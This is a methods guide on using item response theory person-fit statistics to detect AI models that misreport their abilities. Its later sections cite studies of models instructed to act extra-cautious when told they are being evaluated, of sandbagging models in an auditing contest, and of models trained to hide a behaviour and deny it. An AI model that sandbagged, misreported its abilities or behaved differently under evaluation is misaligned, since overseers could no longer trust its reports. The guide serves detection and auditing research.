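New prompts also have to be on the same scale as the borrowed ones. *How Much is Enough?*, a note on linking one year's exam to the next, bases the linking error on the number of test takers multiplied by the number of shared questions. If five models each answer 20 shared prompts with an 80% success rate, the link has a standard error of 1/√(5 × 20 × 0.16), or 0.25 logits. With 100 shared prompts, it would be 0.11 logits.

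### Sample sizes for item fit and DIF

Item-fit statistics need many models because each prompt has only one answer from each model. In the earlier example with 40 models, a prompt's infit had a standard error of 0.16. The standard error is about 0.45 with five models, 0.18 with 30, 0.10 with 100 and 0.07 with 200. With five models, an infit of 1.9 is within two standard errors of the expected value of 1.

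Linacre also cites a rule by Bamber and van Santen on how many parameters a testable statistical model can have. He takes it to mean that a test of item fit needs more test takers than questions. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts would then need more than 1,000 models, which few AI evaluations could include.

DIF tests divide the models into groups, so they need even more. *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* gives a chart based on a t-test between two groups, assuming a standard deviation of 1.88 logits. This is slightly optimistic for yes-or-no answers, for which the equivalent figure is at least 2. With a figure of 2, the smallest difference that reaches the 5% level is:

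D = 2t √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes, and t is the critical value, close to 2. For two groups of 20 models, D is 1.28 logits. It falls to 0.79 for groups of 50 and 0.56 for groups of 100. Testing organisations call a difference of 0.64 logits large, but a difference of that size needs about 77 models per group to reach significance. Even then, the test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

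Unequal groups waste much of a large sample. Comparing 10 models from one family with 190 others gives the same D as comparing two groups of 20. *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection* (Awuor, 2008) found that small and very unequal groups also produced too many false positives.

Published minimum sample sizes for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) in human tests are much larger than most sets of models. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* cites Mazor and colleagues (1992), who considered 200 test takers acceptable only for finding severe DIF. The report also warns that when about 5% of questions are flagged, many of the flags could be false. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that ETS's rule for large DIF often missed it even in large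 samples. Zwick thought better flagging rules would probably allow smaller samples.

### Planning a data set

A simulation is a better guide to sample size than general minimums, which don't account for a particular set of prompts. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* (Schroeders and Gnambs, 2025) explains how to run one, and the R package irtsim implements its framework. The analyst specifies plausible abilities and item parameters, simulates data many times for each of several sample sizes, fits the IRT model each time, and uses the smallest sample that brings the error below a chosen limit.

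After collecting the data, the analyst can simulate new answers from the fitted IRT model, refit the model to them and compare the new parameter estimates with the original ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend this check, according to Bulut. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies it to language models that grade students' answers. The analyst should look at both the correlations and the errors in logits.

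The table suggests which analyses are defensible for different numbers of models and prompts. The standard errors come from the formula, but the recommendations are judgements. They assume the models are reasonably independent and each answers every prompt once, except where repeated reports are listed.

| Models (standard error of difficulty at P = 0.5 and 0.9) | 20 prompts (standard error of ability 0.45) | 100 prompts (0.20) | 500 prompts (0.09) |
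|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.89, 1.49) | Compare reports with measured results directly, without fitting an IRT model | Also compare each model's number of yeses with its successes; use l_z only with borrowed difficulties | Same as for 100 prompts, with more precise totals |
| 30 (0.37, 0.61) | Rasch model with priors, to estimate overall claims and abilities | Also l_z with a simulated cutoff, and tests of easy prompts against harder ones | Same as for 100 prompts; the usual l_z cutoff would flag far too many honest models |
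| 100 (0.20, 0.33) | Rasch model, or 2PL with priors; item fit for severe misfit; l_z detects little in such short rows | Also l_z and group tests; DIF of at least 0.8 logits between equal groups | Also single prompts, using repeated reports from all models |
| 200 (0.14, 0.24) | 2PL with priors; item fit; DIF of at least 0.6 logits between equal groups | Also l_z and group tests | Also single prompts, using repeated reports from all models |

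## Which assumptions matter and how to set a cutoff

When an IRT model describes honest models badly, adding prompts makes the problem worse, because a person-fit statistic then flags those models more often. Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The use of the l_z and l_z∗ person-fit statistics*, therefore advise checking whether the IRT model fits before assessing person fit. It makes sense to work out a precise cutoff only after this check.

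### More than one ability

Alignment evaluation sets often combine prompts from several benchmarks, which may not measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each of their eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Not all of their criteria supported the third factor, so they consider only the finding of "at least two" factors robust.

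Scores on some of the benchmarks were even negatively correlated. Models that did well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. These benchmarks measure conduct, but a set of self-reports about chemistry, coding and persuasion could also reflect more than one trait.

A prompt set that mixes subjects makes honest models look inconsistent. For example, an honest model might have an ability of 1 in one subject and −1 in another. It is given 100 prompts with the same mix of difficulties as the ten-prompt example, half from each subject. An analyst who assumes a single ability will estimate it at about 0. The model then seems to accept too many hard prompts and deny too many easy ones, so its l_z averages about −0.95 instead of 0. The usual 5% cutoff flags it about 25% of the time, or about 68% of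 the time with 500 prompts.

Analysts can check for this with factor analysis or by testing how well IRT models with different numbers of abilities predict the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. On the safety benchmarks, adding a second ability raised the log-likelihood of the held-out answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The Akaike criterion, which uses the same data for fitting and testing, kept improving up to four abilities and did not indicate when to stop adding them.

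The usual remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each subject. A version of l_z called l_zm then combines the evidence from all subjects into one statistic. But separate estimates can hide the misreporting the evaluator is looking for. If a model denies all its chemistry skills, its estimated claimed ability in chemistry will be low, and its denials will fit that estimate. So the evaluator should also compare claimed and measured ability within each subject.

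### Prompts that share a scenario

Evaluators often generate many prompts from one template or scenario, and a model's answers to them are likely to be related even after allowing for its ability. Psychometricians call such a group of prompts a testlet.

In the extreme case, 100 prompts are 25 prompts in four versions each, and a model always answers the four versions alike. If the model's ability is known, l_z then has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the 5% cutoff flags 21% of honest models. More generally, if each group has m prompts of equal difficulty and their residuals have a correlation of ρ, the variance of l_z is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the cutoff flags about 12% of honest models. The effect is smaller when each group mixes easy and hard prompts, because a shift towards yes makes answers to the easy prompts less surprising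 and answers to the hard ones more surprising.

The Rasch testlet model adds a term for the shared scenario:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + u − b)))

Here u is how much better or worse the AI model does on one scenario than its ability predicts. The analyst assumes u is normally distributed around zero and estimates how widely it varies for each scenario.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues developed a version of l_z for this IRT model in *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit Z-Statistics for the Rasch Testlet Model*. It calculates the likelihood of all the answers in a scenario together, averaged over the possible values of u, instead of multiplying separate probabilities. Multiplying can make related answers look much more surprising than they are. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of misreading a scenario and answering both of its prompts with a denial, and otherwise has an independent 5% chance of a denial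 on each prompt. It will give two denials 5.2% of the time, but each denial has a probability of 9.75%, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives only about 1%.

In simulations with 43 and 96 questions, the new statistic, corrected for estimated ability, had false-positive rates between 5.3% and 6.0% at the 5% level. The uncorrected version flagged at most 0.4% of test takers at abilities of −2 and 2.

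Lin and colleagues also analysed a US state science test taken by 12,026 students. They checked the flags by correlating each student's scores on the questions with all students' average score on each question.

| Group of students | Average correlation, testlet version | Average correlation, ordinary l_z* |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Flagged at the 5% level | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Flagged at the 1% level | 0.12 | 0.33 |

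The students flagged by ordinary l_z* were nearly as consistent with everyone else as the students it didn't flag, so many of its flags probably reflect the shared scenarios. The correlation used to measure this consistency is itself a rough measure of person fit, so this evidence isn't fully independent.

An analyst can find dependent prompts with Q₃, the correlation between two prompts' residuals across models. With 30 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so averaging over all pairs within a template is better than judging single pairs.

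### A wrong curve

Fitting the wrong IRT model can produce false flags that don't show up in the overall error rate. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, a 2020 simulation study, found that false-positive rates at a given ability could be greatly inflated even when the overall rate was fairly accurate. Test takers with extreme abilities were the most affected. For example, if two-thirds of the AI models tested are near the average ability, and an analysis falsely flags 1% of those and 13% of the rest, the overall rate is 5%, which looks acceptable.

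This can happen when an analyst uses the Rasch model for prompts with different discriminations. For example, if a prompt has a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 0.5, about 73% of reference AI models with abilities near 0 will say yes. Fitting the Rasch model to their answers gives a difficulty of −1. Its predictions are then accurate for AI models of average ability, but it gives an AI model with an ability of 3 a 1.8% chance of saying no, when the true chance is 7.6%. In self-reports, AI models that claim a lot get high ability estimates, so an honest "no" from one of them will look too surprising.

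Weak models can be affected too. On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor to the 2PL improved the fit according to the Akaike criterion, possibly because the AI judge was lenient on some prompts. If a prompt has a 5% floor that the analyst leaves out, a success with a predicted probability of 1% really has a probability of about 6%.

Sometimes no curve that rises steadily with ability fits an item. *Analyzing the Fit of IRT Models With the Hausman Test* gives an example in which the chance of success falls from 25% to 4% as ability rises to 0, then climbs towards 100%. This could happen when moderately able test takers choose a wrong answer that seems right to people with partial knowledge. Item-fit statistics such as S-X² can detect such curves. The analyst should also check the false-positive rate within several bands of ability.

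### Misreporters among the reference models

Misreports in the reference data make similar misreports look normal. In the ten-prompt example, a model with an ability of 0 has a 90% chance of saying yes to the easiest prompt. If a fifth of the reference models falsely deny that they can do the task, the share of yes answers falls to 72%, and the estimated difficulty rises from −2.25 to about −0.96. A false denial by the model under test then has a predicted probability of 28% instead of 10%.

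The simulations in *The influence of the presence of deviant item score patterns* also tested a remedy for this loss of power in the standardised U3. Repeatedly removing the misfitting rows and re-estimating the item parameters could improve its power.

Removing flagged models from the reference set is risky when the set is small. At the 5% level, an analyst with 30 honest reference models would remove one or two of them in the first round. The remaining models' responses would be more orderly, so the next round could flag models that had looked ordinary before. If most of the reference models misreport their abilities in the same way, this process may remove the honest ones.

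In *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory*, Itaya and Hayashi (2025) point out another problem with removing or down-weighting rows based on person fit: the analyst uses the same data to choose the weights and to estimate the parameters. Their alternative reduces the influence of improbable rows during estimation. One version multiplies each row's influence by its likelihood raised to a power β. In the report's first example, model A's row was 55 times less likely than model B's. With β = 0.1, it would have 67% as much influence as model B's row, and with β = 0.5, only 13%. A higher β gives more protection but less precise estimates when all the rows are honest. The method, developed for the Rasch model, outperformed existing methods across various simulated conditions.

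None of these methods can distinguish an honest outlier from a model that misreports its abilities. An evaluator who has measured results for the reference models can instead choose those whose reports match the measurements.

### Related models and repeated samples

Models from one family often share training data and may make the same mistakes, so they aren't independent test takers. If N models belong to families of m, and answers within a family have a correlation of ρ after allowing for ability, the effective number of models is:

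N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, therefore provide as much information as 10 independent models (30/3). The standard error of a medium-difficulty prompt rises from 0.37 to 0.63 logits.

Testing many models from the same developer adds little independent information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models, of which 36 came from Alibaba and 122 from seven developers. If models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the 36 Alibaba models would provide about as much information as two independent models, and all 192 would provide about as much as 24. Giving less weight to each model from a developer with many models would raise that total to about 51. The true correlation could be lower or higher, and an analyst can estimate it from the residuals.

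Model families also affect which models get flagged. If much of the reference set comes from the tested model's family, a misreport shared by the whole family will look normal. A model with no family members in the set may look odd because of a family-wide quirk that isn't a misreport. Refitting the IRT model without the tested model's family shows how much the flag depends on that family.

Repeated answers from one model are not new test takers either. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again on the Do-Not-Answer benchmark, a typical model's scores changed on only 2.8% of prompts, so the second run was almost a copy of the first. On TruthfulQA the figure was 25%, but its judge scored answers by a similarity threshold, so small changes in wording could change the score. One pair of supposedly different models differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of prompts and from their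 own repeated runs on 10.0–10.2%, which suggests they were the same model under two names. An evaluator should count such a pair as one test taker.

### Simulating honest rows

When the IRT model fits reasonably well, the analyst still has to choose a cutoff. A parametric bootstrap avoids relying on the normal distribution, which suits short rows poorly, by simulating honest rows from the fitted IRT model:

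1. Estimate the item parameters from the reference models.
2. Estimate the tested model's ability from its reports and calculate its person-fit statistic.
3. Simulate a row of reports at that ability, drawing a yes for each prompt with its predicted probability.
4. Estimate ability again from the simulated row, using the same method as in step 2.
5. Calculate the statistic for the simulated row at this new ability.
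6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 10,000 times.
7. For a 5% test, use the 5th percentile of the simulated values as the cutoff. For a p-value, add 1 to the number of simulated values at or below the real one and divide by the number of simulations plus 1.

For statistics such as outfit, where high values indicate misfit, the analyst uses the opposite tail.

Step 4 is easy to forget, and skipping it makes the test too lenient. If we ignore skewness, simulations that keep ability fixed would put the cutoff for set D at about −1.64, so the test would not flag set D, whose l_z is −1.57. Re-estimating ability in each simulation would move the cutoff to about −1.24, and the test would flag it. If the analyst instead estimates ability from measured results, step 3 should simulate both the attempts and the reports, and step 4 should re-estimate ability from the simulated attempts.

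Stricter tests need more simulations. With 1,000 simulated rows, the estimate of a true 5% p-value will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%, and with 10,000, between 4.6% and 5.4%. For a corrected level of 0.0005, even 10,000 rows would produce only about five values below the cutoff, so 100,000 or more would be better.

*Assessment of Person Fit Using Resampling‐Based Approaches* (Sinharay, 2016) describes an earlier method by de la Torre and Deng that simulates the distribution of l_z*. This method's false-positive rate was closer to the intended level than the rate for l_z* with a normal cutoff. Sinharay extended the method to other statistics, ability estimates and ways of resampling, and several versions performed very similarly. The `cutoff` function in Tendeiro's PerFit package simulates rows that fit the IRT model and can show a bootstrap interval around the cutoff.

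The basic bootstrap treats the item parameters as exact. To include their uncertainty, the analyst can also simulate the reference models' answers in each round, refit the IRT model to them and use the new parameters in steps 4 and 5. This matters when there are only about 30 reference models, because errors in the difficulty estimates alone can cause many false flags. If the reference models come in families, the analyst can roughly allow for that by simulating only their effective number, such as 10 instead of 30.

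### Exact tests

Molenaar and Hoijtink (1990), in *The Many Null Distributions of Person Fit Indices*, showed that the distribution of a person-fit statistic can differ considerably between abilities. They compared three ways to handle the unknown true ability: treating the estimate as true, averaging over the abilities in the population, and comparing the row only with others that have the same total. They recommended the last, which removes ability from the calculation under the Rasch model, as in the exact probabilities given earlier for sets B and D.

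There are 252 ways to say yes to five of ten prompts, but about 10²⁹ ways to say yes to 50 of 100. In *Exact Person Fit Indexes for the Rasch Model for Arbitrary Alternatives*, Ponocny (2000) calculates exact values for up to 30 questions and uses random sampling for longer tests. The method can also give the most powerful test of a particular suspicion. A simple way to sample is to simulate rows as in the bootstrap and keep those with the right total. With 100 prompts in the example's mix and 50 yeses, this keeps about one row in ten.

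These tests still need difficulty estimates. Ponocny's *Non-parametric goodness-of-fit tests for the Rasch model* avoids them by holding each model's total and each prompt's total fixed. If one model says yes only to the first of two prompts and another says yes only to the second, swapping their answers to both prompts leaves all the totals unchanged. Under the Rasch model, all answer matrices with the same totals are equally likely. Many random swaps produce a new matrix to compare with the real one, and repeating this gives a p-value.

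The accuracy of that p-value depends on computing time rather than the number of test takers, which makes the method attractive for small sets of language models. However, it doesn't increase the statistical power of a small set, and it can produce false flags when items differ in discrimination or models are related.

### Posterior predictive checks

A Bayesian analyst can draw many plausible sets of abilities and item parameters from the posterior distribution, which combines the priors with the data. For each set, the analyst simulates a new row and calculates the statistic for both the real and the simulated row. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated row fits at least as badly as the real one.

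This procedure accounts for uncertainty in the item parameters, but it tends to flag too few rows because the real row helped determine the parameters used to test it. Sinharay (2015, *Assessing person fit using l∗z and the posterior predictive model checking method*) describes the results for l_z and its modifications as conservative. Combs (2023, *A New Bayesian Person‐Fit Analysis Method Using Pivotal Discrepancy Measures*) writes that resampling methods based on l_z* are more powerful, and proposes Bayesian checks based on statistics with a known distribution.

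Posterior predictive checks may be more useful for testing the IRT model itself. *Practical Applications of Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Assessing Fit* (Sinharay, 2003) found them promising for detecting several kinds of misfit. For example, an analyst can compare the odds ratio between two prompts' answers in the real and simulated data. If the real answers agree much more often than the simulated ones, the prompts probably depend on each other.

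### A percentile of trusted models

The simplest way to set a cutoff is to use scores from models the evaluator already trusts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any run whose l_z fell below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, which was −0.87. The normal distribution would give −1.28. They describe the 10% level as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly.

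Such a cutoff reflects some failures of the IRT model, because those failures affect the trusted models' rows too. But it isn't very precise with few models. The 10th percentile of 30 models is roughly the third-lowest value, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%. With 171 independent models, the range would be about 6% to 15%. If the trusted models are related, both ranges are wider.

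If the trusted models helped to estimate the item parameters and the tested model didn't, the trusted models will fit better for that reason alone. To avoid this, the analyst should leave out each trusted model in turn, refit the IRT model and then calculate the omitted model's statistic. The trusted models should also have estimated abilities similar to the tested model's, since errors in the IRT model can affect strong and average models differently.

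### Errors that remain

The table shows which sources of error each procedure accounts for. Several abilities, dependent prompts and wrong curves share a column because each makes the IRT model wrong.

| Procedure | Estimated ability and short rows | Uncertain item parameters | Wrong IRT model | Misreporters among reference or trusted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cutoff with corrected l_z* | Mostly | No | No | No |
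| Bootstrap with fixed item parameters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bootstrap that refits the IRT model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exact test with fixed row totals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random swaps with fixed row and column totals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Posterior predictive check | Yes, but flags too few | Yes | No | No |
| Percentile of trusted models | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

A bootstrap can't correct a wrong IRT model because it simulates honest rows from that same model. In the example with abilities of 1 and −1 in two subjects, simulating from a one-ability IRT model would give a cutoff of about −1.64, which would still flag about a quarter of honest AI models with those abilities.

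The analyst can measure this error by simulating data from a richer IRT model and analysing them with the simpler one. Simulating the same example with two abilities gives a 5% cutoff of about −2.7. This cutoff restores the intended false-positive rate for honest models with this gap between subjects, but it also misses more misreporters. When each subject has enough prompts, it is better to analyse the subjects separately and set a cutoff for each.

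## Testing the procedure and checking each flag

A cutoff sets how often a statistic flags honest models. To measure how often the statistic detects misreporting, an evaluator needs models that misreport on prompts the evaluator chose. No study seems to have done this for self-reports of ability, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar with a safety benchmark.

### An audit of instructed models

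Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave language models 196 HarmBench prompts. They told the models, in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), that this was an evaluation and that they should be as cautious as possible. They used three versions of this instruction: plain, with a persona, and with an incentive. Each version applied to every prompt, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only to prompts with a trigger phrase. They flagged a run (one model's answers to all 196 prompts) if its l_z was −0.87 or lower. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

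| Instruction applied to | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every prompt | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

As expected mathematically, l_z flagged most selective changes and missed most uniform ones. With the plain and persona versions, it flagged 4 of 21 uniform runs. Honest models would produce at least that many flags about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence of detection. The rate was higher with the incentive version, perhaps because models followed it less consistently, which would make their rows more disordered. Results for the plain version barely changed with only 100 of the prompts, where l_z flagged all 11 runs with one altered category and 1 of 11 uniform runs.

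A second test compared each model's ability, estimated from 40 prompts, with an earlier estimate for the same model, and flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The uniform instruction had raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, while selective instructions moved it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. Together, the two tests caught between 94% and 97% of runs, whichever prompts the instruction covered. But using two tests also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of honest models and their errors are independent, the pair will wrongly flag 19%.

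The comparison with past ability needs an honest earlier record, because if a model has always overclaimed, its claimed ability won't shift. For self-reports, the evaluator can compare claimed ability with measured ability instead.

The audit also tested only one direction of change. HarmBench counts a refusal as a success, so extra caution raised the models' scores. The nearest equivalent in self-reports is a model that claims difficult abilities it lacks. A model that denies easy abilities would change its row in the opposite direction, which l_z might detect more or less often.

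### How far the audit's results carry over

Each condition had only 10 or 11 runs. When a test flags 10 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate has a lower limit of about 72%, and for 8 of 10 the interval runs from 49% to 94%. A lower limit of 90% would require flagging 35 of 35 runs. Pooling the three versions gives 28 of 31 for the single category, with an interval from 75% to 97%. This interval is too narrow if the same models appear under all three versions, because results from the same model would be related.

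The false-positive rate could also exceed 10% for new honest models, because the 171 ordinary models used to set the cutoff were among those used to estimate the item parameters.

The cutoff also shows how much using an estimated ability can narrow the spread of l_z, which is the problem Sinharay addresses. If the ordinary models' scores were normally distributed around zero, a 10th percentile of −0.87 would imply a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 1. The textbook cutoff of −1.28 would then flag only about 3% of ordinary models and miss more of the altered runs.

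Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. They add in a blog post about the work that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. The audit also examined behaviour rather than self-reports, which have their own patterns of difficulty and in which models have a strong general tendency to overclaim.

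The audit's main limitation for finding single prompts is that it flagged whole runs. An analyst who has the answers from those runs could, with little effort, test whether the statistics can also locate a change by ranking the residuals in each run that had one altered category. The test would succeed if most of the 20 largest residuals came from that category.

Flags also appear when nobody has planted anything. Luo and colleagues calculated a version of l_z for each of their 71 models on each medical topic and treated values below −1.96 as misfit. Values were much more scattered for weak models than for strong ones, with a long tail of low values. Most weak models that answered at least three very hard questions correctly fell below the cutoff. Luo and colleagues suspect that the cause is sensitivity to question format, but they note that their analysis doesn't establish the cause. Lucky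 answers to multiple-choice questions could produce the same pattern, because the 2PL they fitted has no guessing parameter.

### How many flags are right

Even if the test is as accurate as it appeared in the audit, most of its flags will be false if misreporting is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain selective misreporting, and the test detects 90% of these while flagging 10% of the honest runs. It will flag 45 runs with misreporting and 95 without, so only 32% of its flags will be correct.

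A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes both have a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate.

| Share of runs that misreport | Flags that are right after one test | Flags that are right after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

The second check on a flag has to use a different kind of evidence from l_z, such as an attempt at the task. Running l_z again on new answers to the same prompts would not be an independent check, because an honest model that is unusually bad at one easy kind of task will probably get a low l_z both times.

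The detection rate would probably be much lower for single prompts, because each prompt provides little information. If 5% of reports are false and the detection rate is 30%, with the same false-positive rate, only 14% of flags would be correct.

### Planting known misreports

An evaluator can test the procedure by planting false self-reports. The evaluator first collects 20 reports and 20 attempts on each prompt, then picks some prompts on which the model nearly always says yes and succeeds, and instructs the model to deny those abilities. This instruction appears only in the conversations that ask for reports, so it can't affect the attempts. To plant overclaims, the evaluator picks prompts on which the model nearly always says no and fails, and instructs the model to claim those abilities.

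In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) selected questions in a similar way to test lie detectors. They instructed models to give false answers to trivia questions and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without that instruction. With self-reports, the evaluator should also check that the model followed the instruction, and count a misreport as planted only if the model's report changed.

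The test needs honest models that look suspicious, to show how easily the procedure raises false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during an evaluation. Two of the models underperformed under certain conditions, and the other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the second team wrongly accused all three benign models and classified only one of the five correctly. For self-reports, suitable decoys would include a model with an unusual but harmless reporting style and a model that follows a neutral instruction of the same length.

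The number of planted misreports should also vary, so that the evaluator learns the smallest number the procedure can detect. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked a measure of memorised test questions in this way, using models that other researchers had trained on known amounts of leaked material. The measure rose with exposure, from 6 percentage points when exposure was light to 23 points in the strongest condition. It stayed near zero for the two models trained only on legitimate practice questions, but two models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

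### Comparing the statistics with simple baselines

For each method, the evaluator should report precision (the share of flagged prompts that have a planted misreport) and recall (the share of planted misreports that the method flags). Some unplanted reports will also be false, since every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same for models about to attempt command-line tasks, with predicted success exceeding actual success by 13 to 41 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore also calculate precision with every flagged false report counted as correct, whether or not it was planted.

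The simplest baseline is the raw gap between a model's report rate and its success rate on each prompt, minus the model's average gap to allow for general overconfidence. With 20 reports and 20 attempts for every prompt, this gap will reveal nearly all the planted misreports. A fit statistic is useful only if it helps the evaluator choose which prompts to attempt when they can't attempt them all. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same number of attempts and counts the misreports it finds.

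Another baseline ranks a model's denials by the share of other models that said yes to each prompt. Under the Rasch model, ranking the denials by their residuals gives the same order if every reference model answered every prompt. This is because, for a given model, a denial's residual depends only on the prompt's estimated difficulty, which depends only on how many reference models said yes. The 2PL can change this order, and methods that use groups of prompts or repeated reports draw on extra information. An evaluator should test whether those methods find more misreports than this baseline does.

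The ranking works better when the misreports are concentrated among the easiest prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with the same mix of difficulties as the ten-prompt example, and a model with an ability of 0 falsely denies being able to do 40 of them. The evaluator checks 50 of its denials, starting with the easiest prompts. If all 40 false denials are among the 100 easiest prompts, the evaluator will find all of them, for a precision of 80%. If they are spread evenly over the easiest 500, the evaluator will find only about 19. Checking 50 denials at random would find about 4 in either case.

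The other models' measured failures are also a strong baseline. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which words each of six models would fail to name from a definition. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's failures better than any of the study's statistical probes of its internal activations.

A procedure that finds planted misreports may still miss misreports that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. One type performed badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages. Three detectors based on internal activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of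 lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Fit statistics use different evidence and might do better or worse on trained models, so the evaluator should repeat the planting test with them.

### Following up one flagged prompt

Once a procedure flags a prompt, the evaluator should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The first is that the provider changed the model between the report and the attempt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the answers of one model accessed through an API differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with about 2% expected from resampling. If the report and the attempt were collected on different dates, the evaluator should collect both again.

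Repeating both also shows whether the mismatch was due to chance. Xia and colleagues gave each model 21 attempts to name each word. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail 20 attempts in a row about 12% of the time, and 20 straight failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. When the models got 20 more attempts at each English word they had never named, they named 11.2% of those words.

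The evaluator should next read the attempts and check the answer key and the grader. Flawed prompts are more likely than sound ones to produce a mismatch, so they will be overrepresented among the flagged prompts. In the word-naming study, people reviewed 640 failures on English words, and a majority of reviewers confirmed that the definition had a single right answer in only 330 cases. An AI judge agreed with people on at least 92% of decisions about synonyms and paraphrases, but on only 66% of decisions about whether a definition fitted just one word. The evaluator therefore needs people to check for ambiguity.

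Rewording the task can reveal a memorised answer, because a model that relies on the original wording will do worse on a paraphrase. But paraphrases can also be harder than the original questions. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues, even models with no planted contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions. The evaluator should therefore compare the model's drop in score with that of reference models. Xiao and Cheng also found that paraphrases did not detect models that had memorised the paraphrased test, but newly written questions of the same kind did.

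### Trying harder to elicit the ability

A model may have an ability that ordinary attempts don't show. Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" 21 times, although it always picked the right word, "unilateralism", from four options. When told that the word began with u, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across all the English words that models had repeatedly failed to name, they named 11.2% on a plain retry, 61.6% when given the correct first letter, and 4.8% when given a wrong one.

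For an overclaim, such a result suggests that the model was partly right about its ability. The evaluator should give similar hints to other models, because a hint can also make a task easier by narrowing the possible answers. Asking a model to reason step by step reveals nothing about the answer, and with this request, success on the English words was 31 points higher than with a retry that used the same number of attempts.

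Elicitation matters most when a model denies an ability and then fails the task on purpose. The report and the result then agree, so the raw gap is zero and an ordinary attempt seems to confirm the denial. A fit statistic adds the most to simply matching reports to results in this case, because it compares the model with others and could still flag the prompt. Both the denial and the failure would be surprising for a model of that ability.

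Training can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. Taylor and colleagues trained the models in their contest on a single correct demonstration of each task, and every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. But some benign models also improved, and the team classified only two of the five models correctly even with this method. The evaluator should therefore train comparable honest models in the same way and check whether the suspect model's gain is unusually large by comparison.

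An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also try changing its activations. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that this restored the full abilities of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had installed the underperformance themselves, so the method might not work as well on a model that learned to hide its abilities in some other way.

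The evaluator can also ask the model whether capable AI systems in general could do the task. If it answers yes for AI in general but no for itself, its denial probably doesn't come from rating the task as hard for AI in general. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that ordinary models also answer differently about themselves, so the evaluator should check whether the gap between the two answers is larger on flagged prompts than on unflagged ones.

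Asking the model why it failed is less helpful. Xia and colleagues let models report a word as either on the tip of the tongue or unknown. The odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were nearly the same whether or not the model could recognise the word (odds ratio 1.06).

### What can cause a flag

The table lists the main explanations and the evidence that would favour each one.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
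|---|---|
| Chance | The mismatch disappears when the evaluator repeats the report and the attempt |
| Ambiguous prompt | Reports or results change with the wording, and people disagree about the right answer |
| Wrong answer key or grader error | The model's answer turns out to be right, or an answer marked right turns out to be wrong |
| Refusal habit | The model also declines harmless prompts on the same subject, often without mentioning ability |
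| Narrow skill gap | The model fails many versions of the task, even with help, although it does harder tasks of other kinds |
| Memorised answer | The model succeeds on the original prompt but does unusually badly on new tasks of the same kind |
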